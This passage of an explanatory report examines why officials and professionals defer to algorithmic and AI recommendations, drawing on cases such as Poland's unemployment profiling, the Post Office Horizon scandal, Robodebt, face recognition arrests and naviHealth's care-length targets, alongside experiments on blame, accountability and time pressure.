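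This overconfidence complicates the argument about fear. Suppose a caseworker overrides the score whenever she feels 70 per cent sure that it is wrong, but is right in only 4 of 10 such cases. If fear of blame stops her, the office's decisions will improve. The same fear would make decisions worse if it stopped a colleague who feels equally sure but is right in 7 of 10 cases. Managers who see only that both women signed can't tell whether fear improved or worsened their decisions.

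### Shared errors and decisions without a right answer

The case for deference depends on the AI being better than the person at the task. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to decide whether faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right only half the time and therefore useless. Among those who thought the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that people working with AI did no better than people working without it on a more skilled task, checking whether social science results could be reproduced. Newer systems might change that result, but an office can't assume that its own software is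 good enough to follow.

Even if the AI is better on average, its users may all make the same mistakes. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that was biased on one type of image. They made errors on that type and almost none on the others. People who worked without the AI found the task easy. In a later experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants who accepted more of the biased advice made more errors and tended to find the AI more helpful.

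Shared errors matter most when an organisation relies on a second opinion. Suppose two caseworkers are each right in 90 of 100 cases and make unrelated mistakes. Both will be wrong about the same family in only 1 of 100 cases. If they both follow an AI that is right in 92 cases, each becomes more accurate, but they will be wrong together in 8 cases because the second caseworker no longer catches the first one's mistakes. If the AI tends to misjudge certain kinds of families, those families will get the same wrong answer however many people review their files.

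Accuracy is also the wrong standard when a decision has no single right answer, as when analysts in Anthropic's trial chose between two sensible measures of productivity. Overriding an AI in such a case can't be counted as right or wrong, so the more-than-half rule doesn't apply. The law may also require an official to consider each person individually, however accurate the alternative is on average.

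Many of the Greek teachers saw marking in this way. Among those who commented with reservations about AI, about three in four raised moral concerns, mostly that it could not take account of a pupil's circumstances. They mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abusive homes, and one asked how to mark a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. In the experiment, a teacher who raised a mark for such a reason would have counted as inaccurate. But such discretion also gave the weaker bail judges room to consider race, and someone who overrides the AI out of prejudice may feel just as sure that she is treating the case individually.

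## Do officials follow computer output before anyone tells them to?

If people comply with software before anyone tells them to, government officials should be among them, because they have bosses, careers and files that somebody may read later. Inquiries, auditors and courts have examined several offices where officials followed a computer's output and harmed people. These cases became known because something had gone badly wrong, so we can't tell from them how common such behaviour is. But they include evidence of what superiors had told officials to do, which experiments with hypothetical decisions lack.

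### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, based on 24 questions. The software answered eight of them from existing records, such as the person's age and education, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and a high total meant that the person was supposedly hard to employ. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that people who said they had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, and that every woman received 1 point for being a woman.

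| Profile | Points | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 22 | Mainly job placement |
| Second | 23 to 59 | The widest range, including training and subsidised work |
| Third | 60 or more | In practice, very little |

An unemployed person could not appeal against a profile, but a counsellor could change it. When the government later asked the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, to abolish the system, it said the counsellor made the final decision.

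Counsellors rarely used this power. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a labour ministry figure from 2015 that counsellors had changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. A later estimate was below 4 per cent. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so at 0.58 per cent she would have changed one or two of their profiles.

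Counsellors were reluctant to change a computed profile partly because they had to justify any change in writing, which took time, while accepting the profile required no justification. The ministry could also see every change in the computer system, and the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes.

The warning did not forbid counsellors from changing profiles. A counsellor who thought a profile was wrong, but left it alone because the ministry might ask questions, would meet all three conditions for anticipatory compliance. The ministry wasn't her employer, since local governments ran the job centres.

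But lack of time could produce the same low rate. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor working at that speed may never form her own opinion about the right profile, and if she does, she may not have time to write down her reasons for changing it.

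Some counsellors were also following orders. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes to profiles because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A counsellor who left profiles alone because of a ban was obeying her manager, but the manager seems to have been guessing what those authorities would dislike.

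Persuasion probably explains less. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work, so those staff are unlikely to have followed it because they found it convincing. The majority didn't call it useless, though, and GISWatch reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker.

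Other counsellors got round the system, whose questionnaire listed 22 possible reasons why a person might find it difficult to take up work but didn't include homelessness. Some chose the nearest answer, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. If a counsellor chooses answers that will produce the profile she wants, she doesn't need to change it afterwards, so the ministry's figures would count her as agreeing with the computer even though she chose the profile herself.

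The ministry's training materials also told counsellors when they could change a profile, for instance if the person's attitude didn't seem to match his answers. The ministry worried that unemployed people would lie to get help. A counsellor who changed a profile for this reason was using her own judgement, but in a way the ministry had invited.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has focused on the mental limitations of individual staff and neglected their working conditions. In her study of the Polish system, she finds that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself all influence oversight. Her argument seems right for Poland, where a counsellor might have behaved quite differently with half the caseload or a manager who didn't mind changes.

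The system ended over a legal issue that had little to do with deference. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to make the ministry disclose the scoring method, then helped persuade Poland's human rights commissioner to challenge the law behind the system. On 6 June 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the government in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018). It held that Parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data job centres could use for profiling, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation.

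Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the withdrawal mainly to this ruling and to an evaluation in job centres. The Supreme Audit Office also found it discriminatory to exclude people in the third profile from most kinds of help. Neither the judges nor the auditors needed to establish why counsellors had changed so few profiles.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Neither Polish profiling, which was a simple sum, nor the two best-known scandals over government computers involved AI in today's sense. One of the scandals was over Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office. Horizon recorded sales and cash at each branch, but sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

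Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) reports that some people were held responsible for small sums, while others went to prison.

The Post Office had told subpostmasters to pay, and they knew what could happen if they refused, so those who paid were not anticipating anybody's wishes. Many never believed the figures. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, refused to accept liability for unexplained shortfalls and lost his contract in 2003. He later led a lawsuit by 555 claimants, and in 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had been unreliable. The chair of the Post Office (2025) has since admitted that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

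It is less clear why the Post Office's own staff stood by the figures. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, concluded that "a number of senior, and not so senior, employees" knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. He added that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that the system was reliable (both quoted in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*).

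Employees who knew about the errors had not been persuaded by the computer. They may have been obeying their superiors, protecting the organisation or worrying about their own careers. Employees who should have known but didn't may have trusted Horizon and failed to check it, which would be automation bias. Williams includes both groups in his conclusion but doesn't say who belonged to which. His conclusion appears in a volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) that is mainly about the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, so it doesn't settle what motivated the staff.

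### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. It looked for people who had been overpaid welfare by comparing the income they had reported with their annual pay in tax records. This comparison was flawed because it averaged their pay over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported that she earned nothing while on benefits. Averaging would spread her pay over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 and would have to prove that she hadn't.

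Staff were formally responsible for checking the debts, but the European Data Protection Supervisor says that many processed debt notices without reviewing them properly. Managers had told them to put volume ahead of accuracy and had set targets for the number of notices. Staff were therefore mostly following orders, and managers had left them too little time to check. If staff also approved debts they believed were false, to avoid the trouble they expected for questioning them, that would be anticipatory compliance, but the targets aren't evidence that this happened.

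At least one member of staff questioned the debts raised under the Robodebt scheme. Early in 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, emailed the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell, to say that Campbell was being "misled" about the use of averaging and that the government was raising debts that didn't exist. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* reports that nobody listened, and that Taylor resigned in July 2017 because she felt she had no other option. The royal commission into the scheme later praised her as someone who had "restored faith" in the public service.

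Other officials had concerns too. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that, in the month Taylor resigned, a senior director at the tax office asked for an assurance about how Campbell's department was using its data.

Taylor and the subpostmasters are evidence against the idea that people simply defer to computers. They worked with the computer's figures every day, saw that they were wrong, and said so. The computer kept its influence because people with more power ignored them. However, people who objected are easier to find afterwards than people who had the same doubts and kept quiet. Taylor's resignation may well have taught her colleagues what to expect if they complained, but we would need to ask them to find out.

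The best evidence of anticipation in Robodebt concerns a minister's wishes rather than a computer's output. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined how the government adopted the policy. It concluded, in a passage quoted by The Northern Daily Leader, that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading but "chose to stay silent", knowing that the minister, Scott Morrison, wanted to pursue it and that it could not deliver the promised savings without averaging.

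The royal commission concluded in 2023 that she anticipated a preference and, without being ordered to, held back something she would otherwise have said. She did this before the scheme existed, so she had no output to follow. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) has since investigated whether Campbell, Morrison and four others engaged in corrupt conduct.

Senior officials besides Campbell were also at fault. *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports that an official investigation found 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell's 12 breaches included a poor response to whistleblowers' complaints and a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme (The New Daily, 2024).

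The Australian Public Service Commission says that almost all of those it investigated "failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged over time". Its explanations include entrenched legal views and an inability or unwillingness to have difficult conversations with ministers. Entrenched views suggest some officials believed the scheme was lawful. Avoiding a difficult conversation with a minister is closer to anticipatory compliance, because the official expects the minister to be displeased.

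### Arrests after a face recognition match

Face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Many US police departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead and to find other evidence before making an arrest.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The state police document that reported the facial recognition match warned that it was only an investigative lead and did not give officers probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. A detective put Williams's driving-licence photo into a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video. She picked him out. Williams, who was innocent, spent about 30 hours in custody.

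A line-up like this adds little evidence beyond the match. The software selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing his photo with that video was likely to see the resemblance too. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer make arrests based solely on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up.

The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that other departments had taken similar shortcuts. Of the 23 departments it examined that had detailed records, 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules. One police report described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match". The newspaper also counted eight wrongful arrests nationwide, and in most of them the police could have ruled the person out through basic work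 such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

These officers can't have been following the written rules, because the rules required them to do more than they did. Time pressure may matter more in military targeting, but it doesn't explain Williams's arrest, which came 15 months after the theft. A phrase like "100% match" suggests that the officer believed the software, or found it convenient to believe it. Some officers may have expected their superiors to want a quick arrest, but they are unlikely to have written that in a police report.

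Durham police in England gave their officers more freedom. From 2017, they used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, which helped officers decide whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme. The European Data Protection Supervisor says officers frequently followed the tool and calls this a classic case of automation bias. But the officers may have agreed with the tool, as is possible whenever people rarely override one.

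### Humanities grants and an immigration app

In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Several scholarly organisations sued, and in March 2026 The New York Times used testimony and documents from the lawsuit to describe how officials had chosen which grants to cancel. Justin Fox, who worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He asked for answers under 120 characters that began with yes or no.

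The president had ordered agencies to stop funding DEI, so Fox was following instructions when he looked for such grants. But he chose to use ChatGPT, probably partly to save himself a lot of reading, and he worded his question so broadly that ChatGPT was likely to answer yes. It flagged, for example, a documentary about Jewish women who did slave labour during the Holocaust. Questioned by a lawyer under oath, Fox defended that classification. This suggests that he didn't privately disagree with ChatGPT, although a witness in his position has an obvious reason to defend what he did.

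Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, was less convinced. According to emails from the lawsuit, he told the DOGE staff that many of the grants on their list seemed harmless, but that the decision was theirs. This looks like obedience, because he was yielding to people who had made clear that they would decide. It also had little to do with ChatGPT, since he would presumably have written the same email about a list that Fox had compiled by hand. The emails and testimony do not establish why either man gave way.

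US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a name and immigration status. In October 2025, the news site 404 Media published a statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee. He said ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He also said an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated the person was a foreigner.

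If Thompson is right and officers received the same message, those who accept a match as definitive are following an instruction. Those who ignore a birth certificate are not, because they were permitted to ignore it but not told to. They might trust the app, be in a hurry, or think their superiors would prefer an arrest. Only the last reason would make it anticipatory compliance. Thompson's statement is his account of what officials said, not a court's finding or the agency's written guidance, and it doesn't show how officers behaved.

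There is also some evidence that the app should not be treated as definitive. In January 2026, 404 Media reported on court testimony by an official of US Customs and Border Protection, which also uses the app. The official said it had returned two different names for the same detained woman, both of them wrong. The problem is older than face recognition. Weggemans cites research from 2011 on citizens whom the authorities had detained because of incorrect entries in immigration databases.

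### What the cases share, and what records are missing

In each case where anticipation is plausible, officials would have been guessing what other people wanted. Polish counsellors had to consider that the ministry could read their changes, and Campbell knew which policy her minister hoped to pursue. They could have acted on these guesses without believing that a computer had authority. In Poland, the software mattered mainly because it let the ministry see when counsellors disagreed with the computer.

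The European Commission's research centre found a similar pattern outside government, in experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, some of them received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when the company had only hinted at those interests. If the hints changed their decisions, that would be anticipatory compliance towards an employer.

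In most of the government cases, officials also had an order, a target or too little time. A quota for debt notices is enough to explain why staff approved them quickly. To find out whether anticipation also played a part, an investigator would need to know what officials thought before they saw the output and what their superiors had already told them. Inquiries are fairly good at recovering written instructions, but they rarely learn what officials first thought because nobody asked at the time.

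The Polish software recorded the changes that counsellors made, but it could easily have collected better evidence by also logging the changes they began and then abandoned. If counsellors had, for example, opened the option to change a profile in 6 per cent of cases and gone through with it in 0.6 per cent, nine out of ten attempts would have ended at the warning or at the empty box for reasons.

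The ministry could then have tested which of the two was responsible. In a random group of job centres, counsellors would still write down their reasons for changing a profile, but the ministry would promise not to look at individual changes. In another group, it would keep looking at changes but stop asking for reasons. If counsellors changed many more profiles in the first group than under the normal rules, they had probably been worried about what the ministry would think. If the increase came in the second group, the paperwork had probably put them off. The ministry would have to leave out job centres where a local manager had banned changes, since counsellors there were already following an order.

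## Does fear of blame make professionals follow the AI?

If people follow AI because they fear the consequences of disagreeing, they should follow it more when those consequences grow and less when they shrink. The elected bail judges behaved this way, following more recommendations to detain just before a vote. There is good evidence about how much other people would blame doctors, but much less about whether doctors change their decisions to avoid blame.

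### Mock juries and missed diagnoses

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge radiologists in a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions, chosen at random, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

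| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged it more harshly if an AI had caught what the radiologist missed. In the brain-bleed case, the rise from 56.3 to 72.9 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. When the AI missed the bleed too, the radiologist fared about as well as one who had worked without AI.

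Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right and become more sympathetic once they learn that it doesn't. But the jurors' sympathy may not have been justified. If half of an AI's flags are wrong, a flagged scan still has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a good reason to look very carefully. Some jurors may have taken 50 per cent to mean that the AI was guessing.

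The study also covers only the blame for wrongly dismissing a flag, but a radiologist's threshold for overriding the AI depends on the blame for wrongly accepting one too. Wrongly accepting a flag usually leads to another scan and an anxious week for the patient, which few people would sue over. Radiologists could therefore feel much more pressure to accept a flag than the jury figures suggest.

That pressure would not make her follow the AI every time. If it cleared a scan that worried her, she could order a follow-up at little risk to herself. A radiologist afraid of blame would investigate whenever she was worried or the AI flagged something, much as a caseworker afraid of blame would follow high scores and overrule low ones. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says the burden falls on patients, who have to go through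 the extra care and tests.

The same team has since found that jurors care how the radiologist reached her decision. In a 2026 study, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent found that she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Jurors may be punishing what looks like carelessness more than disagreement with a machine. We can't tell whether they were reassured because she read the scan twice or because she first read it without the AI, since the study changed both together.

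### Doctors who accept or reject a recommended dose

In an earlier mock-jury study of treatment decisions, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), US adults judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

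Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 on average if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was also 1.22 points for doctors who gave five times the usual amount. It is less fair to compare doctors who accepted a recommendation to give the standard dose with those who rejected it, who scored 3.87, because those who rejected it had also given the larger dose, which would look bad without any AI.

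Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. The same comparison for each group gives the following differences:

| Who judged the doctor | Benefit of AI support, standard dose | Benefit of AI support, larger dose |
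|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The differences of 0.24 and 0.07 could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. German physicians approved about equally of a doctor who gave the larger dose on the AI's advice and one who gave the standard dose on its advice. Their opinions matter because a German court might ask a physician like them whether a colleague had been negligent.

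Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as doctors used AI more, but in the American samples the incentive was only about a third as large three years later. The surveys differed somewhat in their wording and excluded many people who failed checks on their attention or understanding, so this may not be a real trend. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that jurors are becoming harsher towards doctors who disagree with AI.

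The dosage experiments had no condition without AI, so they can't show whether the AI's agreement protected doctors or its disagreement harmed them. The radiology study suggests the difference comes mainly from the harm of disagreement, because an AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist clearly helped the radiologist only when jurors knew how rarely it missed anything.

These experiments measured how people assign blame after a patient is harmed, not what doctors do. A doctor would respond to that blame only if she had some idea of how jurors think and let it affect her treatment. She also has to consider how likely the harm is. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that the AI's advice would hurt her patient should reject it, even if accepting it would be safer in court.

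Doctors who fear blame might also avoid the AI altogether, since it is harder to hold a doctor responsible for ignoring advice she never saw. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that Tinglong Dai, an expert in business analytics, modelled doctors' decisions with malpractice suits in mind. He found that they would be less likely to consult AI when unsure how to treat a patient, contrary to what one might expect. His result comes from a model rather than from observing doctors, but it suggests that fear of blame can reduce the use of AI as well as increase deference to it.

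### naviHealth's one per cent target

Staff at naviHealth, an American company that manages care for insurers, risked a more immediate penalty than a lawsuit. The company's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of six million others and forecasts how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. Case managers, many of them trained therapists, ran the algorithm and recommended whether the insurer should keep paying. A physician reviewer made the final decision.

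UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the country, bought naviHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, later obtained internal documents and interviewed former staff. In articles reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, they reported that the company set case managers a 2022 target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the length the algorithm had forecast, and lowered it to less than 1 per cent for 2023.

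The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm had allotted one of them 17 days. If it had allotted all of them 17 days, the total would have been 459 days, and 1 per cent of that is about four and a half days. A single patient who needed another week would have put her over the target, unless others had left early.

Former employees said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so the target wasn't the only reason.

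UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives staff incentives to do so. It says that medical directors decide on coverage according to Medicare's criteria and that the forecast only helps families and nursing homes plan. A spokesperson said the target was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into why somebody missed it, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients.

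A case manager who recommends ending a stay to meet this target is following an instruction. The company has told her in writing how closely to match the algorithm and, according to the former employees, what may happen if she doesn't. This is good evidence that employers can make people follow software against their own judgement, but it isn't evidence of anticipatory compliance.

Staff may still have learned from the target to anticipate what their managers wanted. It didn't specify which patients to send home, so case managers had to work out when an extension was worth requesting. Former case managers said reviewers refused most of their requests, if staff dared to make them at all. Even before the 3 per cent target, supervisors asked why staff had departed from the forecast and questioned whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. A case manager who has had four requests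 refused may not make a fifth, although nobody has told her not to. If requests remained rare after the company dropped the target, that would be much closer to anticipatory compliance, because staff would be acting on a wish their managers no longer expressed.

The target in these documents was for case managers, but the reporters found that physician reviewers also deferred to the algorithm when staff argued that a patient needed more time. A supervisor admitted that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". That sounds more like automation bias or a heavy workload than fear. The company says it trains its reviewers to read every document in a case.

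### What the lawsuit may reveal

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that employees who depart from the algorithm's projections "are disciplined and terminated". The company told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit". In February 2025, a judge let the families pursue their breach-of-contract claims (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims.

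No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and the case is expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit, as Potter (2026) notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

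The case could produce unusually good evidence about whether penalties change what staff do. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over performance reviews and pay data for the case managers and medical directors who worked on these claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Some of the records go back to January 2017, more than two years before the company began using nH Predict. If staff recommended fewer extensions when the target tightened from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, while their patients were no healthier, the penalty is a likely reason. The public may never see these records, though, since they won't automatically become part of the court file.

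A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the algorithm in 2019. But the company could have become stricter in several ways at once, so the finding doesn't show how much of the rise was due to staff fearing for their jobs.

### AI use in performance reviews

naviHealth's target measured how closely people's results agreed with the algorithm. Other employers have begun to assess whether people use AI at all. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo he made public in April 2025 that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews.

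In principle, a programmer can satisfy such a review while rejecting most of what the AI produces, because she has still used it. But if her employer counts how many of the AI's suggestions she accepts or how much of her code it wrote, each rejection lowers her score, and her position is closer to that of a naviHealth case manager.

Even if the review only asks about use, she may suspect that her managers would rather hear that the AI saved her a week than that she threw its work away. If that suspicion leads her to keep code she would otherwise have rewritten, she meets all three conditions for anticipatory compliance. Lütke's memo shows that some employees have reason to think this way, but not that they reject less AI output as a result. To find out, an employer could introduce the review questions in some teams before others, then compare how often each group discards the AI's work and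 how often the group is right to do so.

### When accountability makes people check

The threat of blame can also make people rely less on a machine. In the flight simulations that psychologists used to study automation bias, people were quite willing to follow a machine they knew could be wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention and indicated which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

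The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than students without it.

In the 2000 experiment on accountability, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for either their overall performance or their accuracy. Neither group could excuse a wrong answer by blaming the aid. naviHealth's case managers had to answer for how closely they agreed with the forecast, so checking whether it suited the patient could only make their target harder to meet.

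A caseworker may benefit less from this kind of accountability than a student in a flight simulation. The student could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was always right, but the caseworker has a neighbour's account and an old file, and may not learn for months, if ever, whether her decision was correct. Her managers would also struggle to judge her accuracy, and might instead ask whether she had followed the score.

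Accountability also had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible that being held accountable adds little. Those who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

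Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough either. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI system that sometimes made mistakes. Participants who were told that the system could be wrong checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those given only general information, but participants who were told that they were responsible for the decision did not. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. If the caseworker's managers want her to question the score, telling her where it goes wrong will probably help more than reminding her that the final decision is hers.

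## Does urgency make people defer more?

A case in the child welfare office can be urgent in several ways. The caseworker may have only five minutes left to decide, which is time pressure. The child may be in mortal danger, which raises the stakes even if the caseworker has all week. The caseworker may be alarmed because she can hear screaming on the line. Or the software may show a red banner reading "urgent" above the score, although neither the case nor the deadline has changed, which is urgency framing.

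Urgency leaves her less time to check the score, which makes automation bias more likely. It also makes an override more burdensome if she has to write down her reasons. In the earlier example with equal blame for either mistake, the paperwork meant she had to be 60 per cent sure the score was wrong before she would override it. If a deadline makes the paperwork three times as burdensome, she has to be 80 per cent sure.

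Higher stakes could raise or lower her threshold. If they multiply both kinds of blame by ten, it falls to 51 per cent, because the paperwork matters little by comparison. If they multiply only the blame for a wrong override, it rises to about 93 per cent. She may also want to share the responsibility, as Harvey and Fischer's experienced volunteers seemed to.

An alarmed person may stop weighing alternatives and look for someone to follow. Urgency framing may suggest to the caseworker that her managers want her to act on the score without arguing, even though it gives her no less time and puts the child in no more danger. That makes it the most direct way for urgency to lead to anticipatory compliance.

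### A few seconds to decide

The 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cells with help from an AI system that nobody had told them to follow, and they saw half of the images under a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues measured their reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

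A rise of that size might be what good judgement requires, because hurried people have more reason to take advice. Let s be the typical size of a person's error and a the typical size of the AI's. If the errors are unrelated and neither party tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

s² ÷ (s² + a²)

Working alone, the experts missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the AI's errors were about as large as the experts' errors without the countdown, the best weight to give the AI's estimate would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 when the countdown was added. This is only an illustration, because the AI was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

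Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. Experts made this switch in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it.

Mistakes made under time pressure were larger, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But there were only 19 mistakes in each group and they varied widely in size, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the images, experts with both the AI and a countdown were still slightly more accurate than experts with neither.

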